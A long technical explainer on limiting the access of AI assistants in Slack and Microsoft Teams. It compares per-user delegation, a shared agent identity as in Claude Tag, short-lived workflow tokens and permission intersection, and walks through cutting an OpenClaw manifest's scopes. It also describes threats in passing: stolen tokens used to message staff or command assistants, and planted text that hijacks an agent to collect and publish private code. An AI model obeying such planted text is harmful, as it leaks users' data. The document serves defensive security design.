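Most importantly for a stolen user token, a single `chat:write` scope still covers messages to both people and apps, with no separate permission for messaging other apps. Slack's *bot_message* explains that a receiving app can detect whether a bot sent a message, but the app's developer decides how to handle it. In 2024, Slack advised developers that it may be appropriate to treat other bots as regular users.

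The apps that receive these messages can include other AI assistants. By default, anyone in a channel with Claude Tag can address it, according to Anthropic's *Restrict access*, and it sometimes replies to messages that don't mention it. A request sent with a stolen user token would appear to come from a colleague. Outsiders without a token can also try to command an assistant by posing as a trusted user. Chen and colleagues found that neither Slack nor Teams let apps click buttons or send slash commands, so a confirmation button is safer than a typed "yes".

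### What a narrow bot token cannot do

If a stolen token belongs to a bot that has only `chat:write` and is in three channels, the thief can post in those channels and send direct messages to staff, always under the bot's name. If the developer has turned off the app's Messages tab, where people see its direct messages, Slack documents an error for attempts to post there.

The thief can't read anything with this token, including replies, so a false message has to get the victim to do something elsewhere, such as opening a link. The thief also can't use the token to change the assistant's name, post as a real person or post in any other channel. They can't post in a direct conversation between two colleagues either, unless one of the colleagues uses the assistant's slash command or shortcut there.

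If a deployment tool accepts typed commands from bots in one of the three channels, the thief can still try to issue them.

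## Choosing whose permissions the assistant uses

A narrow bot token keeps a thief from reading anything, but it also keeps the assistant from answering questions about what colleagues have said. An assistant that answers such questions has to read, so the people who set it up must decide whose permissions it reads with. They have four main designs to choose from:

- Per-user delegation, in which the assistant acts with the permissions of the person who asked.
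- A shared agent identity, in which the assistant has its own accounts and gives everyone in a given place the same access.
- Temporary borrowed access, in which the assistant gets extra access for one task and loses it afterwards.
- Intersection, in which the assistant opens something only if its own account and the asker's account may both open it.

Products often mix these. Claude Tag, for example, uses a shared identity in channels and per-user delegation in most direct messages.

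### Acting as the person who asks

Slack built its Real-time Search API, which lets AI apps search Slack, around per-user delegation. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* explains that a search returns only what the person running it may see. Suppose a manager and a new recruit at the invented 400-person company both ask what the company decided about closing an office. The manager's answer can draw on 45 private channels, but the recruit's can't unless the recruit belongs to them too. Slack applies its existing permissions, so nobody has to configure this difference.

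Kemple, a senior director at Slack, points out that the app also doesn't need to copy messages out of the platform. A copy could still show someone messages from a channel they have left.

Since a bot token can search only public channels, the assistant needs a user token from each person whose private conversations it will search. According to PromptQL's *How to Set Up a Slack AI Bot With Per-User Access*, a vendor's guide, a request should then go through these steps:

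1. The assistant receives the question through its bot token.
2. It matches the Slack account to a person in the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins, usually by work email. Someone with no match gets no access.
3. The first time that person needs a source, such as a document store, they connect it through OAuth.
4. The assistant fetches the answer with that person's token and posts it with the bot token.

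Some teams take a shortcut and use the installer's user token for everyone. PromptQL warns that this gives the whole channel the installer's access. It recommends checking for this mistake by asking the assistant the same question from a high-access account, a low-access account and an unknown account.

Per-user delegation limits each request to what one user can read, but it makes the assistant's store of tokens much more valuable to an attacker. If all 400 employees connected their accounts with the four history scopes, someone who copied the store could read all 900 public channels, all 300 private ones (each has at least one member) and all 6,000 direct and group conversations. That is as much as an app with Discovery access could read. A shared bot's single token gives access only to the channels the bot is in.

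Stored results can also undo the protection. Kemple advises developers to keep a running summary of each thread so the assistant doesn't have to reread the thread for every message. If that summary includes something the assistant found with the manager's permissions, and the assistant uses the summary to answer the recruit, Slack's check on the original search no longer protects that information.

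Logs are another weak point because services often record an agent's request exactly as if the person had made it. After an incident, nobody can tell the two apart (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*). The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, recommends tokens that name both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it. A Slack user token has no separate place for the agent's identity, although Slack knows which app it issued the token to.

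### One identity for the whole channel

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Slack on 23 June 2026, gives each channel one Claude that everyone there shares, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). This shared Claude uses accounts that an administrator has set up for it in Slack, GitHub and other services, and its access stays the same whoever asks.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why having an assistant act as the user breaks down. Agents now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people often direct the assistant at once. If three engineers and a product manager are fixing a bug together in a channel, no one person's permissions are right for the whole task.

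The argument about unattended work is the weaker of the two, because a Slack user token doesn't expire by default and an assistant could technically keep acting for someone who has gone home. However, nobody would be supervising the use of that person's access. The argument about several people is harder to answer. If the assistant switched to the permissions of whoever wrote last, its abilities would change in the middle of a task, and material it fetched for one person would still be in the session when the next person took over. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* accepts both of Anthropic's reasons, though it is otherwise critical of Claude Tag.

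Administrators give Claude access through bundles, which group connections to other services, code repositories, permitted internet domains and instructions. According to Anthropic, an administrator can attach a bundle to all of Slack, to one workspace, to one channel or to every channel whose name matches a pattern. Anthropic calls the first three levels "scopes", which are different from the scopes on a Slack token.

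All public channels in a workspace share one Claude identity, and each private channel has its own. So Claude can't reach code from the legal team's private channel unless an administrator has granted it access there, and what it learns in that channel doesn't appear in the wider workspace. Claude can also have different credentials for the same service in different channels. In an example from Anthropic, it has read-only access to the data warehouse from a general channel, but can read and write from the data team's private channel.

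A channel inherits the bundles attached to its workspace and to Slack as a whole, in addition to its own. If two bundles hold credentials for the same service, Anthropic says Claude uses the one attached to the narrowest place and doesn't try the other if that one fails. Code repositories follow a different rule. Pluto Security, a security company, points out that granting access to every repository across all of Slack also gives that access to a channel the administrator meant to limit. An auditor should therefore read the access table on each channel's page, which includes inherited items, rather than check the bundles one by one.

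A shared identity makes Claude easier to audit because its actions appear in each connected service under an account set up for it. Revoking that identity ends its access everywhere at once. Scheduled jobs run with the channel's access rather than their creator's, according to Anthropic, so they don't depend on one employee's account.

How much access to give the assistant is less clear. In the same June post, Anthropic reports that the teams that benefit most give it generous access from the start, but advises administrators to begin with a few channels, read the audit trail and extend access one grant at a time. Only the gradual approach fits the principle of least privilege.

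### When the channel becomes the access control

When an assistant uses a shared identity, its access to a connected service doesn't depend on the permissions of the employee making the request. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) contrasts this with Slack's GitHub integration, which acts as the person who runs the command and shows only what that person can see. With Claude Tag, someone who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's bundle includes it.

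Anthropic warns administrators that a bundle attached to a public channel gives its access to anyone who joins, so the channel's joining rules effectively control access. Inviting someone to the channel lets one more person use Claude's access, though it doesn't expand that access.

At the invented company, all 400 employees could use a customer database attached to the whole workspace, since any of them could open a channel and invite Claude to it. If the database were attached to a private channel with 12 members instead, only those 12 could use it until one of them invited someone else. An owner can also attach bundles by channel name, for example by attaching incident-response tools to every channel whose name starts with `inc-`. Anthropic notes that anyone who can rename a channel can then give it a matching name, and Claude gains those tools in that channel if it is already a member.

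Tenable also found that some connections use a real person's credential, despite the term "agent identity". For GitHub, Claude uses its own app, limited to repositories that the organisation's owner has chosen. For other services that connect through OAuth, such as Google Drive, the bundle reuses the credential of the administrator or owner who connected them. If an administrator connects Drive while logged in to a personal work account, everyone in the channel can ask Claude about any document that administrator can open, which is the same installer's-token mistake the product was meant to prevent.

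A shared channel can expose someone's private documents unless the administrator connects each service with an account that belongs to the assistant. In a June post, Anthropic said this exposure could never happen because no personal credentials were involved. It now says these connections use the account the administrator set up for Claude in each service. Pluto Security recommends dedicated service accounts with obvious names, such as `claude-tag-github`. An administrator can check which account Claude uses by giving it a small test task and looking at the connected service's log.

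Tenable, which has a partnership with Anthropic, submitted its findings on 30 June 2026 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic replied a little over two hours later and explained how the access model works. On 2 July it confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments on the set-up process to the product team. Tenable's timeline lists no fix, which is consistent with Anthropic regarding the shared access as intended.

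Anthropic lets companies limit who can direct Claude. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can require users to have a connected Claude account and a role that permits Claude Tag. But according to Anthropic, all the built-in roles permit it, so the company can exclude an employee who has an account only by assigning a custom role without that permission. Someone with several roles keeps access if any of them grants it. When an excluded colleague replies in a thread, Claude can read the reply as background but doesn't act on it. On the smaller Team plan, the only available restriction is to limit Claude to members of the organisation.

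These controls limit who can ask the assistant questions, but colleagues who are excluded can still read its answers. Tenable therefore advises companies to review channel membership and bundles together, let only named administrators add people to sensitive channels, and choose per-user delegation wherever the task allows. Mattermost, another workplace chat platform, can automatically enforce some of this. A company can restrict a private channel to employees with certain attributes, and the platform then removes members who no longer match. In public channels, the same rules are only advisory.

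### The user-level checks Anthropic promised

In June 2026 Anthropic announced plans for two additions to Claude Tag. With just-in-time credential grants, a user would approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. With an identity-aware overlay, Claude would act only when both the channel's bundle and the requesting user's permissions allowed it. Tenable says companies will be able to combine the channel and user checks or rely on user identity alone in a given channel.

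Neither appears to have shipped by early December 2026, when Claude Tag was still in public beta. The current design lacks the overlay. According to Anthropic, if a connection in the channel can open a document that the asker's own account can't, Claude can read and summarise it for that person.

Anthropic has released something close to the just-in-time grant. In July 2026, it limited personal connectors, the tools an employee links to their own Claude account, to direct messages. Claude can now use them in channels too. The prompt mentioned earlier, which only the employee sees, lets them allow the use, allow it but review every result before it posts, or refuse. If they allow it, Claude works with that employee's permissions and only on their request.

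Unlike the promised grant, this lends Claude the employee's access and leaves the access of Claude's own accounts unchanged. It also doesn't have to be temporary, because an employee can save their answer for future requests. Claude then stops prompting them for tasks in which they mention it. Administrators can't switch the feature off for channels, but on the Enterprise plan they can require the employee to review every result.

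The feature also partly answers Anthropic's own question about whose permissions apply when several people are directing the assistant. During such a task, Claude treats other people's messages in the thread as information and is designed to take instructions only from the person whose connectors it is using. Scheduled work never uses personal connectors. So per-user delegation can work in a shared channel, but it gives up the collaboration that led Anthropic to a shared identity.

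Curity objects that when Claude uses its own accounts, the connected service never receives the identities of both the agent and the person who asked, so it can't apply rules that depend on the person. Curity sells software that addresses this problem, but the criticism is sound. Anthropic gives administrators a log of who requested each task, which helps after an incident, but a connected service such as a data warehouse can't use that log to refuse a request as it happens.

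### Access that lasts for one task

Slack's workflow tokens are a clear example of temporary access on a chat platform. Through the "borrowed visibility" described earlier, a workflow can read a private channel that the person who started it has joined, even if its bot hasn't. The token can't be refreshed and lasts up to 15 minutes, but often less, because Slack revokes it as soon as the workflow step succeeds or fails.

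Suppose the manager at the invented company wants a summary of a private channel about a reorganisation. The manager starts a workflow and picks the channel in its form, and the workflow reads the channel. The workflow's token stops working when the step ends, so if the step takes 40 seconds, a stolen copy is useless after that. An ordinary bot token, and any stolen copy of it, would keep working after the summary was finished.

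Borrowing the channel membership of the person who starts a workflow can only add to the bot's access. Slack first checks whether the bot itself is in the channel, and if it is, the workflow can see the channel no matter who started it. Companies that want access to private channels to depend on who started the workflow should therefore keep the bot out of those channels and let it borrow that person's membership. The token doesn't allow anything that requires a user scope, so a workflow started by a manager can't search the manager's direct messages or post as the manager.

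The design suits short tasks that a person starts. A step that runs for an hour would outlast its token, and a workflow that starts on a schedule presumably has no person in the channel whose visibility it can borrow. Borrowed visibility covers only Slack channels, so the assistant can't use it to open a document in Google Drive.

For other services, South suggests a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. An agent that needs permission for something risky sends a request describing the action to the person's device, and the person approves or refuses when convenient. The agent can continue with other work while it waits. In South's example, an agent spends weeks setting up a new employee and needs approval for a signing bonus above the usual limit.

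People stop reading approval requests if they get too many. An agent that adjusts an advertising budget can make hundreds of changes in seconds, and South expects users to approve them by reflex. South recommends fixed limits for routine actions, such as a spending cap that the advertising service enforces, and individual approval only for unusual ones.

### Requiring both permissions

To compare the designs, let *A* be everything the assistant's own account can open and *U* everything the user can open. With a shared identity, the assistant reads from *A*. With per-user delegation, it reads from whatever part of *U* the user has agreed to. With borrowed access, it reads from *A* plus a chosen part of *U* for a short time. The intersection, *A* ∩ *U*, contains only what both can open, so it is never larger than either set.

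If the assistant can open only what both its own account and the person asking are allowed to see, a mistake in either set of permissions exposes less. When an administrator gives the assistant's account too much access, a junior employee still can't use the assistant to read beyond their own permissions. When the finance chief asks a question, the assistant still can't open the chief's private files unless an administrator has also given it access to them. An attacker who takes over the assistant through planted text can also reach less data.

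When an assistant uses a Slack user token, Slack checks both the token's scopes and the person's memberships. This limits access only roughly, because a company can't use scopes to restrict the assistant to reading only the support team's channels.

A full intersection is harder to build because either the connected service has to know both identities or the assistant's software has to keep an accurate copy of every service's permission rules. According to South, as of October 2025 no widely used protocol supported agents shared by a group of people. Intersecting with the asker's permissions also does not work for scheduled tasks, which have no asker.

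### Who reads the answer

All four designs control what the assistant can read, but everyone in a chat channel can read what it writes. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a channel. The officer is allowed to see salary data and the agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it may post confidential salaries in front of people who aren't allowed to see them, even if nobody has stolen anything or tricked the agent.

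To compare the designs, suppose the channel has three members and the company has four relevant files: a staffing budget, a salary sheet, a project plan and a board paper. The finance chief can open all four, the payroll clerk can open only the budget and the salary sheet, and the project manager can open only the budget and the project plan. An administrator has given the assistant's own account access to the budget and the project plan. The chief asks in the channel whether the company can afford two more engineers.

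| Design | Files the assistant can draw on | Who could see something they can't open |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user delegation | All four | The clerk (project plan, board paper) and the project manager (salaries, board paper) |
| Shared agent identity | Budget, project plan | The clerk (project plan) |
| Borrowed access, with the chief lending the salary sheet | Budget, project plan, salary sheet | The clerk (project plan) and the project manager (salaries) |
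| Intersection with the asker | Budget, project plan | The clerk (project plan) |
| Overlap of everyone in the channel | Budget | Nobody |

The intersection does no better than the shared identity here because the chief can open everything. If the clerk had asked, the intersection would have limited the assistant to the budget. The leak is prevented only if the assistant is limited to the permissions all the readers share, and South notes that agents have no standard way to calculate that overlap.

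The overlap also shrinks quickly as a channel grows. Anthropic suggests that administrators match each channel's access to its least-privileged member, but this channel doesn't have one, because the clerk and the project manager can each open a file that the other can't. To be safe, an administrator has to grant only the access they share. Even then, the assistant's answer stays in the channel, and Tenable points out that new members can read earlier messages.

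For Slack's own messages, the Real-time Search API deals with much of this by matching results to the place where someone asks. This works because Slack can check both what the chief can read and what kind of place the question came from. Slack has no such control over a salary sheet in Google Drive.

When Claude Tag uses personal connectors, the chief decides whether to review results before Claude posts them. If the chief opts to review them, Claude shows the chief each result privately first. Otherwise, Claude checks results for sensitive material, including pay records, and holds back what it flags. Anthropic cautions that the check is not a guarantee and doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access.

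A one-to-one direct message avoids the problem because only the person who asked reads the reply. Wu, of Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that people handling very sensitive data, such as personnel records, can message Claude Tag directly. These conversations use the employee's own Claude account and connections. If an employee hasn't connected an account, Claude instead uses its shared identity and the bundles that a channel created by that employee would have, according to Anthropic. This exception is for a limited time, and companies can turn it off. Group direct messages also use the workspace's shared bundles, so they don't avoid the problem.

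### Matching the design to the task

| Task | Suitable design | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answering one employee's question, including about pay or personnel | Per-user delegation in a one-to-one direct message | The employee has connected their own account |
| Searching Slack for someone in a shared channel | Per-user delegation through the Real-time Search API | The assistant doesn't reuse one person's results for another |
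| Weekly digests, incident monitoring and other work that runs unattended | Shared agent identity | Each connection uses a dedicated account, not an administrator's |
| Several people working on the same code or data | Shared agent identity in a private channel | Every member may see everything in the bundle |
| Summarising one private channel on request | Slack workflow token | The bot isn't a member of the channel, and the summary goes only to people who are |
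| Using one person's calendar or documents in a shared channel | Per-user delegation with review | That person approves each result before it posts |
| A payment, deletion or other single risky action | Temporary approval for that action | The request describes the action, and requests are rare enough that people read them |
| Questions about a system where channel members have different clearances | Intersection, if the connected service can check both identities | The channel's other members may see the answer; if the service can't check both, use a separate private channel for each clearance |

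## Cutting the assistant's scopes, channels and files

For an assistant with a shared identity, such as the incident monitor in the table above, the company has to cut what the assistant's own token can access. In the simplest case, from Slack's *Less Is More*, an app that posts a daily summary to a channel needs only the `chat:write` scope, not even `channels:read`. Most assistants also have to read messages, so the company has to work out which messages they need.

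### The procedure

1. Write down each task in a sentence, including the channels it concerns.
2. Find the Slack request or event that each task needs.
3. Grant only the scopes for those requests, and record the reason for each.
4. Add the bot only to the channels in the task list, and leave out file access unless a task depends on files.
5. Use separate credentials for reading and writing where the tasks allow it.
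6. Test that the tasks work and that other requests fail.
7. Repeat the review on fixed dates and whenever the tasks change.

Salesforce also advises developers to start from the requests and events an app needs, then look up the scopes they require. For example, an app that checks whether a channel exists has to list channels, which requires `channels:read` for public channels and `groups:read` for private ones.

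For the third step, a company can borrow the standard that Slack applies to apps in its Marketplace, the public catalogue of Slack apps. Slack's reviewers want each scope tied to a feature they can see working. "Allows the app to read channel information" fails because it only restates the scope. An actual reason would be that the app lists channels so that users can choose where notifications go. Slack doesn't accept planned features as a reason. Internal apps don't go through this review, but a company can record a one-line reason for each scope in a few minutes, which makes later reviews much quicker.

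### A broad manifest cut down to one job

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers or servers. To connect it to Slack, a company creates its own Slack app from a manifest, a settings file that lists the app's features and scopes. The base manifest in OpenClaw's *Slack manifest and scopes* has 23 bot scopes. Companies can add the `chat:write.customize` scope, which lets the assistant post under a chosen name and icon. They can also add a user token, for which OpenClaw lists 13 typical scopes. The manifest is broad because OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant.

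Suppose the invented 400-person company wants the assistant only to summarise incidents in 12 public channels. When an engineer mentions the assistant in a thread, it replies there with a summary. The app needs three scopes for this: `app_mentions:read` so that Slack can notify it of the mention, `channels:history` to fetch the thread, and `chat:write` to post the reply.

The company should remove the user token first. OpenClaw's scope list for that token includes all four history scopes, so if the manager from the earlier count authorised it, OpenClaw could read 1,080 conversations. Without the token, the bot can read the 12 channels it belongs to and any direct conversations people have with it. OpenClaw loses Slack search and can't read conversations that nobody has added the bot to.

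OpenClaw has a setting for this token, `userTokenReadOnly`, which is on by default and stops OpenClaw from posting as the person. Slack doesn't enforce it, so if someone has added `chat:write` to the token, a thief can post as that person even with the setting on. The 13 typical scopes only allow reading, so a token with only those can't be used to post. It can still be used to read everything the manager can, whatever the setting.

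The company can then cut the 23 bot scopes in this order:

| Scopes removed | Feature lost | Scopes left |
|---|---|---|
| `mpim:history`, `mpim:read`, `mpim:write` | Taking part in group direct messages | 20 |
| `im:history`, `im:read`, `im:write` | One-to-one conversations with the assistant | 17 |
| `groups:history`, `groups:read` | Working in private channels | 15 |
| `files:read`, `files:write` | Reading attached logs and screenshots, uploading files | 13 |
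| `pins:read`, `pins:write` | Reading and changing pinned messages | 11 |
| `reactions:read`, `reactions:write`, `emoji:read` | Emoji acknowledgements, looking up custom emoji | 8 |
| `usergroups:read` | Replying when someone mentions a group the bot is in | 7 |
| `commands` | The `/openclaw` shortcut | 6 |
| `assistant:write` | Agent View, Slack's interface for conversations with assistants | 5 |
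| `channels:read` | Looking up public channels and their members | 4 |
| `users:read` | Looking up people's names | 3 |

The number of scopes removed is a poor measure of how much risk was removed. Dropping `emoji:read` changes almost nothing, but dropping `groups:history` stops the bot's token from reading messages in private channels that colleagues add the bot to.

OpenClaw added the `im:write` scope in January 2026 because its assistant couldn't open direct conversations to reply in them. If the company removes it, a thief could still send staff direct messages with `chat:write`, so the company should also turn off the app's Messages tab, which OpenClaw's manifest turns on.

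Removing `files:read` causes the most inconvenience in this example, since engineers often attach logs and screenshots to incident threads. They can paste the important lines into the thread instead. If that is too awkward, the company can restore the scope, but the assistant will then be able to download every file in its 12 channels, because Slack has no scope for log files alone.

Even an emoji reaction can set off other software, as the earlier experiment with the Ziri app showed. Without `users:read`, the assistant sees message senders as ID codes, so the company can give it a short list of the on-call engineers' codes and names. A thief could then no longer fetch the whole staff list, but could still see the codes of everyone who posts in the 12 channels.

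The manifest also subscribes the app to 16 kinds of event, including every new message in the channels the bot has joined. By default OpenClaw ignores channel messages that don't involve it, but Slack still sends them. This job needs only the event for mentions, though with that event alone, engineers have to mention the assistant again for each follow-up question.

### Channels, credentials and tests

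OpenClaw's *Slack access control* describes an allowlist of channels where the assistant will work. Administrators have to enter channel IDs, because OpenClaw silently ignores every message in a channel listed by name. They can also switch off groups of actions, such as pins and reactions, which are all on by default.

These settings limit what someone can do by manipulating the model. They don't restrict a thief who uses the stolen token to send requests directly to Slack, so the company also has to remove the bot from every channel outside the 12 and check regularly that nobody has added it to others. The assistant's token can't list its channels once `channels:read` is gone, but an auditor can list the bot's public channels with a separate token.

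Separating reading from writing takes more work, because OpenClaw normally uses one bot token for both. The company could leave OpenClaw with only the two reading scopes and have a small separate program post the summaries through an incoming webhook instead of with `chat:write`. A thief who found the webhook could post only in its one channel, not message all 400 employees. The company would need 12 webhooks, or would have to post all the summaries in a single channel. Slack's restriction by network address doesn't cover webhooks. The split also achieves little if both credentials are in the same configuration file.

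Editing the manifest doesn't remove scopes from an existing token, so the company has to revoke the token, reinstall the app and check that the `x-oauth-scopes` header lists exactly three scopes. In a test workspace, someone should then ask the assistant for a summary in each kind of thread the engineers use. A request for the history of a public channel outside the 12 should return `not_in_channel`, and a request to list files should return `missing_scope`. OpenClaw presents its manifest as the expected one, so some features may fail messily with only three scopes, and it is better to find this out before an incident.

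### Controls for administrators

Limiting one assistant's access doesn't help much if colleagues can install another with broader access, so the company should turn on app approval. Workspace Owners can appoint app managers to help review requests.

Approval also helps when a developer changes an app's scopes because, according to Slack, members may have to request the app again. If an app manager restricts the new scopes, people can keep using the existing version but can't install the updated one.

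Slack advises companies to write a scope policy with three tiers:

- Always allowed, with `commands` and `chat:write` as examples.
- Requires approval, with `channels:history` and `users:read` as examples.
- Restricted to exceptional cases, with `admin` as the example.

The tiers are a sensible start, but `chat:write` doesn't belong in the first tier for an AI assistant because of what a thief could post with it. Slack's examples also don't distinguish between bot and user tokens. `channels:history` opens 12 channels to the incident bot's token and 900 to any employee's user token, so a company should review that scope on the bot token and restrict it on user tokens.

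According to Slack's *Configure automations for app approval*, administrators can automate part of the review by rating each scope as high, medium or low risk and writing rules that approve, deny, dismiss or restrict requests. The feature is available on all plans. Slack applies the first rule that matches, and a new rule does nothing until someone activates it. Removing a rule doesn't undo approvals already made under it.

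Slack's app approval rules can compare an app's scopes with a risk list using either "includes any of those in" or "includes only those in". Suppose an administrator has rated `chat:write` low and `files:read` high, and the first rule approves any app whose scopes include any from the low-risk list. An app requesting both scopes is then approved automatically. To prevent this, the administrator should put a rule restricting high-risk scopes first, and automatically approve only apps whose scopes are all low-risk.

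For the regular reviews, Slack publishes sample scripts that list every app in a workspace with its scopes. The Bash version looks for bot scopes under `settings` in the manifest, but OpenClaw's manifest has them under `oauth_config`, so the script may print "N/A" for an app with 23 scopes. It also doesn't list user scopes. An auditor should test it on an app with known scopes before trusting the output.

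Companies should remove unused apps, because their tokens keep working. Slack's *Remove apps and custom integrations from your workspace* explains that a company can remove a third-party app entirely or disable one person's authorisation, which is useful when only one user token is the problem. Once app approval is on, only owners and app managers can remove apps. On Enterprise plans, someone in each workspace has to remove an app that the organisation has restricted, according to Slack's *Manage apps in an Enterprise organization*. To decide which apps to remove, a company can ask each app's owner what task it performs. If an app has no owner or no task, the company can remove it and see whether anyone complains.

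### Rate limits on apps outside the Marketplace

On 29 May 2025, Slack itself also introduced limits on reading messages for commercial apps from outside its Marketplace. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), the limits are meant to prevent unvetted apps from copying conversations in bulk. Before listing an app in the Marketplace, Slack reviews its security and compares its scopes with what it does, but doesn't certify the app.

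The limits cover new apps and new installations of existing ones. Slack first planned to include existing installations too, postponed this from September 2025 to March 2026, and then dropped the plan. In *Did anything change around the Slack Integration Limits?*, a thread on the forum of the work-management tool Fibery, one participant complained that Slack had changed its mind several times.

Some vendors lost features. Plain, which makes customer-support software, announced in its *Slack Integration Update* that it would stop importing replies in threads that began before its bot joined the channel. Dust, which sells a platform for AI agents, wrote in July 2025 that the limits made copying Slack data impractical, and it suspended new connections of that kind. According to Dust, Slack's updated terms also prohibit bulk indexing by Marketplace apps, so listing its app there wouldn't have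 restored the feature.

*About Slack's new rate limits*, from the newsletter APIs You Won't Hate, suggested that Slack wanted to keep its data away from language models and stop customers from using their own messages to power one. It also said the limits applied to apps that companies build for themselves. But Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* said on 3 June 2025 that existing internal apps would keep their previous limits, and the current rule exempts all internal apps. Kemple, in a post updated in April 2026, repeated that companies face no restrictions on reading their own Slack data through internal apps, and said Slack had taken developers' concerns about control into account when it designed its Real-time Search API.

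Internal apps did once hit the limits by accident, receiving rate-limit errors for about three hours on 26 September 2025. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) traced the errors to a mistake in how a recent change distinguished between types of app.

The suspicion about motives is hard to settle because the limits both slow down a thief who has stolen an unlisted vendor's token and steer AI vendors towards Slack's own search service. They don't protect an internal assistant such as the company's OpenClaw app, because a thief could use its token at full speed.

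The exemption for existing installations gives companies a reason to leave excess scopes on old, unlisted apps, because removing scopes means reinstalling the app. Dust warned customers who had connected before 29 May not to reinstall its app, because the lower limits would then apply to them. A company with an old installation of an unlisted app should decide whether the app's speed is worth the excess scopes.

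### One team or one site in Microsoft Teams

Microsoft offers narrower versions of the tenant-wide permissions described earlier. With resource-specific consent, a team's owner can approve an app's access to that team when adding the app, if the company's administrators allow this. The permission `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` lets the app read channel messages in that team only, and `ChatMessage.Read.Chat` does the same for a single chat. Without either, a Teams bot in a channel receives only the messages that mention it, so it can't summarise the earlier discussion.

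If the 12 incident channels belong to one team, the incident assistant needs this permission only for that team and can't access conversations outside it. The permission can't be limited to particular channels within a team, so if the team also has 20 channels on other subjects, the company should move the incident channels into a team of their own.

The application permission `Sites.Selected` gives an app no access to files until an administrator grants it read or write access to particular SharePoint sites. A team's standard channels share one site, so an assistant that can read one standard channel's files this way can read the files of all the team's standard channels. Each private channel has its own site.

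Granting a narrow permission doesn't cancel a broader one. An app with both `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` for one team and `ChannelMessage.Read.All` for the tenant can still read every channel until an administrator removes the tenant-wide permission.

### What scopes can't express

Even with three scopes, the incident assistant can do more than its task requires. To summarize one thread for an engineer, it only needs to read that thread and post one reply. Its scopes let it read the full history of all 12 channels and post any text in them at any time. A scope permits a type of action and can't be limited to a particular message or file.

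In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace and compared the data each requested with what its advertised features needed. Fifty of the apps (81%) requested more than they needed. Two researchers independently judged each app's needs from its description, but the exact figure is uncertain because they couldn't see the apps' code. Often the developer had no narrower option. Uber needs flight dates from confirmation emails, but Google's scopes make it request access to all of a user's email.

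OAuthHub, the researchers' system, runs a filter on the user's own phone or computer that holds the token, fetches the data, removes whatever the app hasn't declared a need for and sends on the rest. In the Uber example, it selects the flight emails and sends only the flight dates. In a test, 18 computer science students took an average of 9.1 minutes per task when programming with OAuthHub, against 18.0 with the ordinary method. Their filters removed at least 95% of the data in the three reading tasks, measured on the researchers' own emails, calendars and forms. In a survey of 100 people, the share unlikely to grant Zoom access to their calendar fell from 42.5% to 12.0% when the request went through OAuthHub.

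A personal device is a poor place to run such a filter for a chat assistant, because any colleague in a channel can call on the assistant while the device's owner may be offline. Li and colleagues examined 218 apps, including Slack apps, and OAuthHub could not support six of them for the same reason. The company could run the filter on a server instead. For the incident assistant, the filter would hold the Slack token and pass on one thread at a time, so a manipulated model couldn't request the other 11 channels.

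Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and replace the scope with the user's task. Their system, PAuth, works like this for the instruction to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent can't alter it.
2. The bank's server uses a language model to translate the text into a rule stating which payment to expect.
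3. The credit card company's server reports the balance, say $1,200, in a signed message.
4. The bank checks the agent's request against the rule. It accepts $300 to the card company, and it asks the user about $301 or any other recipient.

An ordinary scope for transfers would allow all of these payments. The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 requests that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient. Nineteen of the tasks and 73 of the requests came from a simulated Slack. PAuth stopped all 634 requests and referred them to the user. It let all 100 tasks through without asking the user when the researchers wrote them out in full, but only 71 in their original wording. One original task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary" Slack channels, using details in someone else's message. PAuth needed the colleague's name, email address and channels in the instruction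 itself.

The results are strong for payments and invitations, where a server can compare exact values, but they transfer less well to an assistant that mainly produces text. PAuth treats anything a language model writes as unpredictable, so it would presumably ask the engineer to approve every incident summary before it is posted. The researchers also wrote the requests that departed from the assigned tasks themselves, and they describe their tasks as favourable. To use PAuth, either Slack would have to adopt it or the company would have to run a trusted intermediary that applies the rules and holds the tokens.

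A proposal from October 2026 limits how long an agent holds access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, start the agent with a small baseline and let it borrow more within limits its owner has set. Each loan expires, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example, and costs units from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

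cost = *s* × (sum of *h* × *w* over everything borrowed)

where *w* is the power of each permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering) and *h* rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on three dangerous properties, namely untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

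In the paper's example, a coding agent repairing a public project uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute to read the code and 12 to read and write it. If it reads first and holds write access for only six of the 20 minutes, it uses 93 units instead of 240. In a second scenario, planted text tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget prevents it from borrowing more, but the refusal rule blocks publication throughout.

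Parkinson and colleagues present these figures as an illustration from a short simulation, and it is unclear whether real agents would choose cheaper access. The refusal rule might also stop ordinary work. An incident assistant reads messages that many people can write, handles sensitive details and posts replies, so the rule would block it if a company counted posting as a way to send information out. Slack's ordinary bot tokens don't suit short loans of access, though its workflow tokens come closer.

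### The case for broad access

Many companies leave access broad on purpose. Kemple writes that agents need company data to be effective, and Anthropic has reported that the teams that benefit most from Claude Tag give it generous access from the start. The cut-down incident assistant, for example, can't find the cause of an outage that began with a change someone announced in a thirteenth channel, so an engineer has to search by hand during the incident.

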